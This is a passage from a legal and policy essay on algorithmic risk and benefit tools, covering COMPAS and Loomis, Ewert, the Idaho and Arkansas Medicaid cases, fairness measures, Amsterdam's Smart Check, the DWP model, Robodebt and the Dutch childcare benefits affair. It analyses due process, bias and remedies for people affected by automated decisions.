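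Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence and had received one based on group data. Northpointe's own guide agreed that the tool predicts how groups behave. The corrections department even warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But it held that a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge more information, and so helps to individualise the sentence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. (A third argument, that the tool should not take account of gender, failed because the court thought that doing so made it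 more accurate.)

The court put three limits on the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat them as the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

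- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
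- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that someone cannot live safely under supervision will normally send that person to prison, so a score that influences the decision about supervision will also influence the decision to imprison. Loomis's judge had cited the scores when ruling out probation. The Supreme Court nevertheless concluded that they had received "little or no weight". It relied partly on the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without them, which a defendant has almost no way to disprove.

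The most important criticism is that Loomis could correct his own data but could not contest the weights. If the report had listed the wrong number of arrests, he could have had it corrected, but neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether the error mattered. He also could not argue that the tool gave too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, because he did not know how much weight it gave them. The warnings do not solve this, because a judge learns from them that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process rights.

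Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that is right, a court would lose little accuracy by using a simple public formula.

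### Who must show that the tool works

The lack of a local validation study led only to a warning in Wisconsin, but in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the government over a similar lack of validation.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their results had influenced his security classification, the service's recommendations on parole and its refusals of escorted trips outside prison. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on people who were not Indigenous. Ewert's expert thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, but could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound.

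The deciding question was who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. The Supreme Court disagreed. By statute, the prison service must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible, so Ewert had to show only that it had not taken them. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It had researched some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done nothing to check these five. The Supreme Court held that if the service wanted to keep using them, it had to at least find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous people.

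Two judges dissented on this point. They read "information" as facts about a prisoner, such as age and criminal record, which the service had to record accurately. Under their reading, Ewert, much like Loomis, could have corrected his file but could not have made anyone test the method.

The majority's approach suits statistical tools better, because one person can rarely prove that a tool fails for people like them. For instance, no defendant in Pennington County could have discovered from his own file that the score for predicting missed court dates was unreliable for Native Americans.

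But Ewert's victory was narrow. It rested on the wording of one statute, and the court rejected his constitutional claims because he had not shown that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk or were unrelated to the government's aims. The judgment also did not change any decision about him, and according to the court's summary, he would still have to apply for judicial review to do that. The title of Amy Matychuk's commentary, *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, gives an idea of the effort involved.

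### Explaining the procedure actually applied

European law deals more directly with secrecy. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her credit standing insufficient in an automated assessment. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken data protection law by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, then asked what the agency must tell her.

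The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's answer in case C-203/22. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because she could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The PSA's public points allow the shoplifter to work out this kind of explanation for himself.

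Without the word "actually", an agency could describe only how its tool is supposed to work. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the agency must explain any discrepancy between the result it disclosed to the customer and the result of its actual profiling.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever there is a trade secret. Under these rules, Northpointe would have had to show its weights to a judge, though the judge might still have kept some of them from Loomis.

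The ruling has limits as a model for courts and welfare agencies. It is meant to let people use their statutory right to contest automated decisions, whereas a judge formally decides each criminal sentence. European data protection rules apply to welfare agencies, but separate legislation covers most of criminal justice. Explaining a result also does not justify the tool that produced it. A claimant may learn that being five years older would have changed the result and still have no evidence that age should count for so much.

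### Idaho's disability budgets

A case from Idaho shows what claimants can find when they learn how a tool calculates its results. The state pays for care that allows adults with developmental disabilities to live outside institutions. An assessor records each person's needs, and software then calculates an annual budget. For one woman in 2011, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then adjusted for her other needs.

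Some people's funding fell by as much as 42% around 2011, after the state introduced a new formula. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Recipients sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the case grew to cover about 3,600 people.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes the flaws a lawsuit uncovered in the software Idaho used to set people's budgets. The state started with 3,512 people's records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had other problems, such as a $24 million budget for one person, and the software ultimately used only 733 records. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but nobody had checked the actual number. Before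 the state abolished human reconsideration of the tool's figures, 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up.

The state replied that people spent less, on average, than their budgets allowed. Judge Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", because hundreds of people could still have budgets that were too small.

The appeal process could not make up for the tool's errors. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined that phrase, and the manager did not have to explain a refusal. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. A few points in the assessor's scoring booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, yet the state barred people from using the booklet at hearings to protect the publisher's copyright. Most recipients needed help to appeal, and 859 of them had no legal guardian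 and did not live with a close relative.

The judge found violations of due process at almost every stage. He ordered the state to plan how it would define "health and safety", let people use the booklet's scores on appeal, and find each person a competent representative before confirming a cut. He also held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the state to improve it and test it regularly. This order went further than *Loomis*, because the state could not comply with it just by improving its letters and hearings.

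Two differences help explain why the Idaho claimants won and Loomis lost. Idaho's software set the budget, whereas Loomis's judge was free to ignore COMPAS. The claimants also had evidence of the tool's errors, which they obtained only because the state had to disclose its data. A defendant who has to prove that a secret tool is unreliable before a court will order disclosure may never obtain the evidence to prove it.

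The parties settled in 2016, and the settlement let people copy their scoring material, including the booklet, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. But the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state had still not introduced a fair new system when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. When Idaho considered a different tool, the tool's publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual. A federal magistrate judge ruled that a complete ban on access, even during appeals, was "antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho.

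### Arkansas's home-care cuts

Arkansas had long relied on nurses to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person on Medicaid should receive. In January 2016 it began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, and almost half of the people on the programme lost hours. One of them was Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) that his care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. His family began to consider a nursing home.

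Some lawsuits challenged the notices telling people about cuts. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge found the notices inadequate and ordered the state to explain each cut in plain terms, refer to the relevant parts of the method, and be as specific as practicable about the person's health and the hours lost. Courts in Alaska and North Carolina had already acted against notices that did not properly explain how an assessment had led to a cut.

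Ledgerwood and others argued instead that the state had not properly consulted the public before adopting the algorithm. A statute can require such consultation even though the common law does not. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the claimants alleged an average cut of 43%, and the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order stopping their cuts. The Associated Press (2018) reported that in May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm, which by then covered about 8,000 people, until it had adopted proper rules.

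This victory did not last, because the state adopted an emergency rule and kept using the formula. The judge held the state in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding five to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. The state could not return to the old system either. The newspaper's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the federal Medicaid agency told the state it could not use nurses' discretion to allocate the hours. A requirement to consult the public can delay a tool and expose it to criticism, but it does not entitle anyone to a different result.

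Arkansas introduced another tool in 2019, and similar complaints followed. In *Elder v. Gillespie*, three people said the state had cut off or reduced their care even though they had appealed in time to keep it in the meantime. They went without the disputed care for two to three months. The state said this was a mistake. The federal appeals court let the case continue and held that people have a clearly established right to adequate notice of a cut.

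ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* describes a similar claim that the same appeals court dismissed in August 2025. Gillian Filyaw, a Nebraska woman, said that the notice ending her Medicaid coverage had denied her due process. The court dismissed her claim because she had not alleged a continuing violation, and states are generally immune from federal lawsuits over past violations. The Arkansas claimants avoided this problem because the state would reassess them every year under the same system. People whose benefits have ended for good may find that harder, even if their notice was just as bad.

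### What Mathews v Eldridge requires for one cut

None of these rulings entitles people to every safeguard that might help them. *Goldberg v Kelly* required a hearing before welfare was cut off, because people who wrongly lose welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait. Six years later, in *Mathews v Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. Judges decide how much protection a person is owed by weighing three factors: the person's interest, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost.

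Ledgerwood had a strong interest because he stood to lose 24 hours of care a week and possibly his home. The risk of error also looks high, since his hours fell while his needs stayed the same. This does not prove a mistake, because the nurse could have been too generous before. Against this, the state had to divide a limited budget consistently among about 8,000 people.

The result depends on which safeguard he asks for. Suppose that Arkansas cuts 4,000 people's hours and that 400 of the cuts are mistaken. Letters with specific reasons cost $20 each, or $80,000, and lead to the correction of 200 mistakes, at $400 per correction. Sending a second nurse to all 4,000 people costs another $1.2 million and corrects 150 more mistakes, at $8,000 each. If a mistaken cut lasts 12 weeks and care costs $15 an hour, someone in Ledgerwood's position loses care worth $4,320. On these invented figures,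 the state must send the letters but not the nurses, and 150 people lose care because correcting each mistake would cost more than the care is worth.

Judges do not normally calculate like this, and the price of care is a poor measure of what a person loses by moving into a nursing home. If we value the loss at more than $8,000, the state must send the nurses too. But any version of the test that weighs costs will leave some mistakes uncorrected. The Supreme Court acknowledged this in *Mathews*, writing that procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

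This has the uncomfortable consequence that as a recommendation tool improves, the remaining exceptions have a weaker claim to extra procedure, although each loses as much as before. Suppose a better tool makes only 40 mistakes in the 4,000 cuts, and the safeguards catch the same proportions as before. Each correction now costs $4,000 with the letters, which is barely worthwhile, and $80,000 with the nurses.

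Defenders of the test can argue that no procedure catches every mistake and that money spent on second nurses might otherwise pay for care. The test governs only how hard an agency must look for mistakes, and does not allow it to keep one that somebody has proved. In Idaho the test helped the claimants, because a tool that failed 10% to 15% of people needed much better safeguards. But Judge Winmill added that he was "not requiring perfection", and a claimant affected by one of 40 mistakes in 4,000 cases would have a much weaker claim.

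## The rule against bias applied to recommendation tools

Judges developed the rule against bias for officials who have already made up their minds or have a stake in the result. A claimant can see all the evidence, answer it well and still lose before such an official. When people call a recommendation tool biased, they usually mean something different, statistical bias, where the tool's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

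In Australia, a claim of actual bias needs clear evidence of a "high probability" that the decision-maker had a closed mind, Huggins writes in *Addressing Disconnection*, a 2021 study of automation and administrative law. Apparent bias is easier to show, because it is enough that a fair-minded and informed observer might doubt the decision-maker's impartiality. But both tests concern somebody's state of mind, and a tool can make twice as many mistakes about one group as about another without anyone being partial. Huggins concludes that the rule against bias is unlikely to help people challenge biased software.

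English law has been unsettled too. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, found no clear understanding of how the law would apply to decisions made by machine learning. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, lectured on the ways judicial review "is and is not yet adequately suited" to scrutinising such decisions.

### Who could be the judge in its own cause

The agency is the party most obviously open to a suspicion of bias, because it keeps whatever it does not pay out. Amsterdam expected to save €2.4 million a year with Smart Check, a tool for selecting welfare applications to investigate, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports estimated savings of £4.4 million since May 2022 from a British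 model that flags suspicious requests for benefit advances.

However, an official who decides claims without software serves the same public budget. If that interest disqualified an agency, no agency could decide any claim. The objection would be much stronger if the money reached the person deciding, for example through a bonus for each overpayment recovered. Software does make it easier for an agency to seek more recoveries, because lowering the score at which the tool flags people can put thousands more under suspicion without any official changing their mind about anyone. But the cutoff is a general rule, so the people flagged have no right to a hearing on it.

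A vendor wants to sell its tool but normally gains nothing from what happens to a particular defendant. A contract that paid it a share of recovered benefits would change that. Even then, an Australian claimant would have difficulty establishing bias, because in *Hot Holdings v Creasy* (2002) the High Court held that a decision is not necessarily tainted when people who supplied information for it have an interest in the result. Huggins expects courts to treat programmers similarly. Canadian law looks stricter, since *Baker* applied the rule to a junior officer who had only made a recommendation. But that officer had written about the applicant herself, and a vendor usually knows nothing about the individuals its tool scores.

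An official who simply follows the tool may have no stake in the decision. The concern is then automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) call this tendency well documented, but it is hard to turn into a legal claim. Australian courts allow predisposition but not prejudgment. Huggins thinks a claimant would need evidence that the official held a strong and inflexible belief in the tool's superiority. Figures showing how often the official had followed the tool would not be enough, and the official could answer that the score was only one factor among several. The sentencing judge's decision in *Loomis* was upheld on much the same ground. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the existing research that judges over-rely on risk scores, so a defendant could not point to a general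 pattern either.

### A tool fixed before the hearing

The PSA's developers fixed its points long before the New Orleans shoplifter's arrest, and nothing he says in court can change what last year's missed hearing adds to his score. If a judge announced before the hearing that a missed court date would count against him whatever the reason, a fair-minded observer would surely conclude that the judge had a closed mind. The tool can seem open to the same objection.

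I expect the comparison to fail in most bail cases. Legislatures also set rules before any case is heard, and nobody calls a judge prejudiced for starting from a statute. The observer cares whether the person deciding can still be persuaded, and the New Orleans judge can read the hospital letter and disregard the score. A judge who told the defence lawyer that no letter would ever make a difference would have prejudged the case, but the evidence would be the judge's remark, not the existence of the tool.

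If an agency forbids its officials to depart from the score, fettering of discretion is a better complaint than bias. The agency's own instructions may prove it, and no one's state of mind is relevant.

The rule against bias works worst where no person makes the decision, although such a procedure is the least open to persuasion. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official typed details into a template and sent the resulting letter without checking it. The letter appeared to waive almost all of the taxpayer's roughly A$335,000 interest debt. He borrowed money and paid the sum it asked for, and the tax office then told him that it had sent the letter by mistake. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. On that reasoning, an automated refusal might not be a decision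 that a court can review, so the claimant might never get to argue bias. Huggins prefers the dissenting judge's view that what counts as a decision should depend on the facts and context. Another Australian judge, Melissa Perry, has suggested that applying fixed code to a discretionary decision, with no human oversight, could be a failure to exercise the discretion.

It is also unclear how much the imaginary observer knows about software. An observer who knows nothing about it will not suspect bias. A knowledgeable one may discover that the training data are skewed against a group, but that is evidence of statistical bias, which is visible only across thousands of cases.

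### The dispute over COMPAS

For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, for over 7,000 people whom police there had arrested during 2013 or 2014. They then looked up which of these people faced new charges within two years. COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but in different ways. Its false positive rate, the share of those who did not reoffend whom it had rated medium or high risk, was 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. White defendants who reoffended were more likely than black defendants who reoffended to have had a low score.

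When Angwin and colleagues controlled for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

Northpointe, the developer, disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant much the same for both races because similar shares of the black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. This property is called calibration within groups. Both sides could be right about the numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool gives only high and low scores, and a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups.

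| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, re-arrested | 300 | 150 |
| High score, not re-arrested | 200 | 100 |
| Low score, re-arrested | 100 | 150 |
| Low score, not re-arrested | 400 | 600 |
| Re-arrested, of those with a high score | 60% | 60% |
| Re-arrested, of those with a low score | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 33% (200 of 600) | 14% (100 of 700) |
| Future arrestees given a low score | 25% (100 of 400) | 50% (150 of 300) |

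The tool meets Northpointe's standard exactly, since a high score means a 60% risk of reoffending in both groups. But among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to get a high score as those in Group B. The groups differ only in their base rate, which is 40% in A and 30% in B.

To give Group B the same error rates as Group A, the tool would instead have to flag 225 of B's 300 future arrestees and 233 of its other 700 members. Police would re-arrest only 49% of those 458 people, so a high score would mean a 60% risk for Group A and a 49% risk for Group B.

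A better design cannot avoid this. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of its future arrestees whom the tool flags, and *f* its false positive rate. The odds that a flag is correct are then (*t*/*f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the odds can be equal only if *p* is also the same, unless the tool has no false positives, and no such tool exists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe equal base rates as highly unusual.

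The two standards address different concerns. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants to know whether his race makes a wrong flag more likely. I find Northpointe's standard less reassuring than it first appears, because the base rates come from arrests. If police arrest members of Group A more readily for the same conduct, some of the conduct behind A's 400 arrests also occurred in Group B but went unrecorded. A tool can be perfectly calibrated to such data and still pass the effects of that policing on to the court.

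Researchers have mostly tested tools against a standard like the developer's. Desmarais and colleagues found in their review that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found that they predicted less well for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

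Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits affair showed how badly automated fraud detection could go wrong. Caseworkers were screening every welfare application and passing suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a tool to take over the screening so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of the investigations would be justified.

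The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the news organisation Lighthouse Reports, points out two weaknesses in these data. They could contain caseworkers' prejudices, and they were unrepresentative, because more than half of the cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

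The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but the direction of the bias depends on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

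The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the last, where it looks biased against Dutch ones. These figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases counted as worth investigating, so the COMPAS problem arises here too. The city chose to equalise the second row across the two groups because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

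When the city tried the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and among the other cases they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between facts associated with migration and faulty applications, and the gap almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting had widened another gap, between full-time parents and everyone else.

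In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city, however, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

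The small size of the pilot may explain part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a gap of about 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the city could neither be sure that the model discriminated nor rule it out.

The city had required itself to be certain of preventing discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had already asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

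After stopping the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the Pulitzer Center published its account.

### A newer audit in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept its model despite finding disparities. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences for every protected characteristic it examined, including age, disability and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department published a fuller assessment in July 2025.

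The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model refers each group to staff with how often staff then refuse the payment. Some age groups were more likely to be referred than people aged 35 to 44, although their referrals were less likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were also referred more often than UK nationals, but staff refused payment to both groups at equal rates after a referral. The department treats both results as reasons to retrain the model, but they differ. The finding on age suggests that the model refers some people with too little reason. Northpointe would call the result on nationality fair, because a referral is equally likely to be correct for either group.

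Neither measure gives the false positive rate, so the assessment does not show how much more likely the model is to flag an honest foreign applicant than an honest British one. The department could analyse only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. It concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and that it should keep using the model, which finds fraud about three times as effectively as random checks. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, later looked into the treatment of foreign nationals and closed the matter without further action, as it reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

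### Remedies, and the person they miss

If a decision-maker has a stake in the result, the remedy is to have someone else decide and to ban commissions and bonuses that depend on the result. A closed mind also calls for a new decision by another person. Agencies can also help prevent closed minds. DWP does not tell its reviewers that the model referred a case, and it mixes in cases from a control group, so reviewers cannot simply defer to the model. This works when a tool only selects cases for checking, but it would not work for bail, where the judge is supposed to weigh the score.

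Replacing the official does not remove statistical bias if the next official uses the same tool. A court that found bias would probably order a new decision without the tool, but Huggins notes that nothing would ensure that anyone repaired the tool for other people. Discrimination law fits better because it addresses effects on groups, and Cobbe notes that biased software may breach it when a protected characteristic is involved. A duty to test the tool, like the one Canada's prison service breached in *Ewert*, would also help, provided that somebody has the power to stop a tool that fails. Claimants in Australia might argue that a decision based on bad statistics is legally unreasonable. A court there once struck down a decision because the rules behind it contained a "statistical fallacy", though unreasonableness is difficult to establish. Giving human deciders more power would not reliably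 remove bias, since judges' overrides can themselves introduce racial differences.

None of these remedies for statistical bias is certain to help the shoplifter. In the example with two groups, equalising the error rates raised the number of people wrongly flagged in Group B from 100 to 233 and did nothing for the 200 wrongly flagged in Group A. A court could truthfully report that it had removed the disparity even though it had wronged more people.

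A better tool might make fewer errors in both groups, but an audit would still only count those that remained. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam on Smart Check, objected that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole but unfair to migrant women, or fair to migrant women but unfair to those in certain postal codes. Auditors can keep dividing the groups, but the error rates become less reliable as the groups get smaller. There may be only one 22-year-old man in New Orleans who missed court because he was in hospital. No audit could measure a false positive rate for him alone, and he would still need a judge to read the letter.

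## Making exceptions in automated welfare decisions

A judge decides every bail case, so there is always someone to read the shoplifter's hospital letter. Welfare agencies pay millions of people, and in most cases no official looks at the file. A claimant with unusual circumstances therefore needs a way to reach an official with the power to change the result. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands ran large benefit systems for years without giving claimants an effective way to do this.

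### Robodebt's averaging

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The process compared income figures and made no predictions. According to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, software took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported to the benefits agency.

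Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, when he earns nothing. He reports all this correctly. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | Half-year in work | Half-year on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
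| What the software assumed he earned | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit he received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | No claim | A$400 |

His earnings average A$500 a fortnight over the year, but he did not earn A$500 in any of the 26 fortnights. The software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits, a total debt of A$2,600, when he actually owes nothing.

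Averaging works for someone whose pay is steady. But people usually claim an unemployment benefit because their pay has stopped, so the rule did not fit a large share of the people it was applied to.

The man then had to explain the discrepancy. If he did not provide enough information, the department decided that he owed the money, and it could recover the debt from later benefits, his tax refund or his bank account. The department was asking him to show when he had earned his income because its calculation used an annual total, which did not include that information. He might have to find payslips from a job he had left years earlier.

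Robodebt was also unlawful. Entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, and the government eventually admitted that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. Beach quotes the Royal Commission into the scheme, which found that government lawyers had raised this concern in late 2014. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

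According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

People could appeal to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging, but the government carried on. A tribunal decision settled one person's debt and left the method in place for everybody else. In Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), the welfare law scholar Terry Carney reports that external review corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. If everyone had one debt, that would be a little over 200 people. Carney adds that review helped only those with the resources to pursue it, and that the agency's printouts of its calculations were very hard to understand. An exception that each person has to win separately is a poor remedy for a mistake affecting hundreds of thousands. (Michigan's unemployment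 fraud system also made false accusations on a large scale in the same decade.)

### Compensation for Robodebt

The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2021 it agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, which lawyers used to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. This led to a new settlement, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in additional compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

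Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Most people who repaid a debt based on averaging can receive A$1,750 without producing evidence. Many of those who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. In an individual assessment, a claimant can seek much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but must document the harm. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the period for fixed payments. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

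Individual attention is expensive as well as slow. The settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration, or A$480 per registered person.

The compensation needed an exception because, under the ordinary rules, such payments can be taxed or recovered, and could count as income for people on benefits. Ministers have promised legislation to prevent this, according to the Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

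### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays childcare benefit in advance, using parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and works out the correct amount later. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each new application, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the highest-scoring ones went to an official. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

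A high score led only to a check. The recovery rule applied afterwards, which became known as "all or nothing", ruined families. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, of which the state advanced €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. The parents can prove that they paid €1,500 of their share. If the benefit covered the same proportion of the €11,500 in proven costs, they would be entitled to €9,583 and would have to return €417. Under all or nothing, they lost their entitlement for the whole year and had to return the full €10,000.

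The authority often stopped the benefit while it investigated. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The model caused only some of this. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, whatever their individual scores. A person looked at the files the model selected, but this protected parents very little because officials believed the law required full recovery and did not let them consider hardship.

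For years the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, agreed with them. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved, and had to weigh the consequences of recovery. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions in the meantime, so on the court's later reading, the law had already allowed exceptions during the years when officials and judges were telling parents it allowed none.

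### Redress for Dutch parents

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress, and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The awards paid total more than €1.7 billion, according to answers published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The whole operation also covers debts, family support and further damages, and its budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

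The redress operation shows how many victims a brief check can miss. Staff first gave each applicant a brief check. In the full assessment that followed, they had more time and information, and parents could tell their own story. About 14,740 parents, a third of all recognised victims, failed the brief check but were recognised after the full assessment. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the brief check, and some of them may have been victims too.

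Applicants can also object to decisions. Of the objections officials had ruled on by the end of 2025, 37% succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to object, so this does not mean that 37% of all decisions were wrong.

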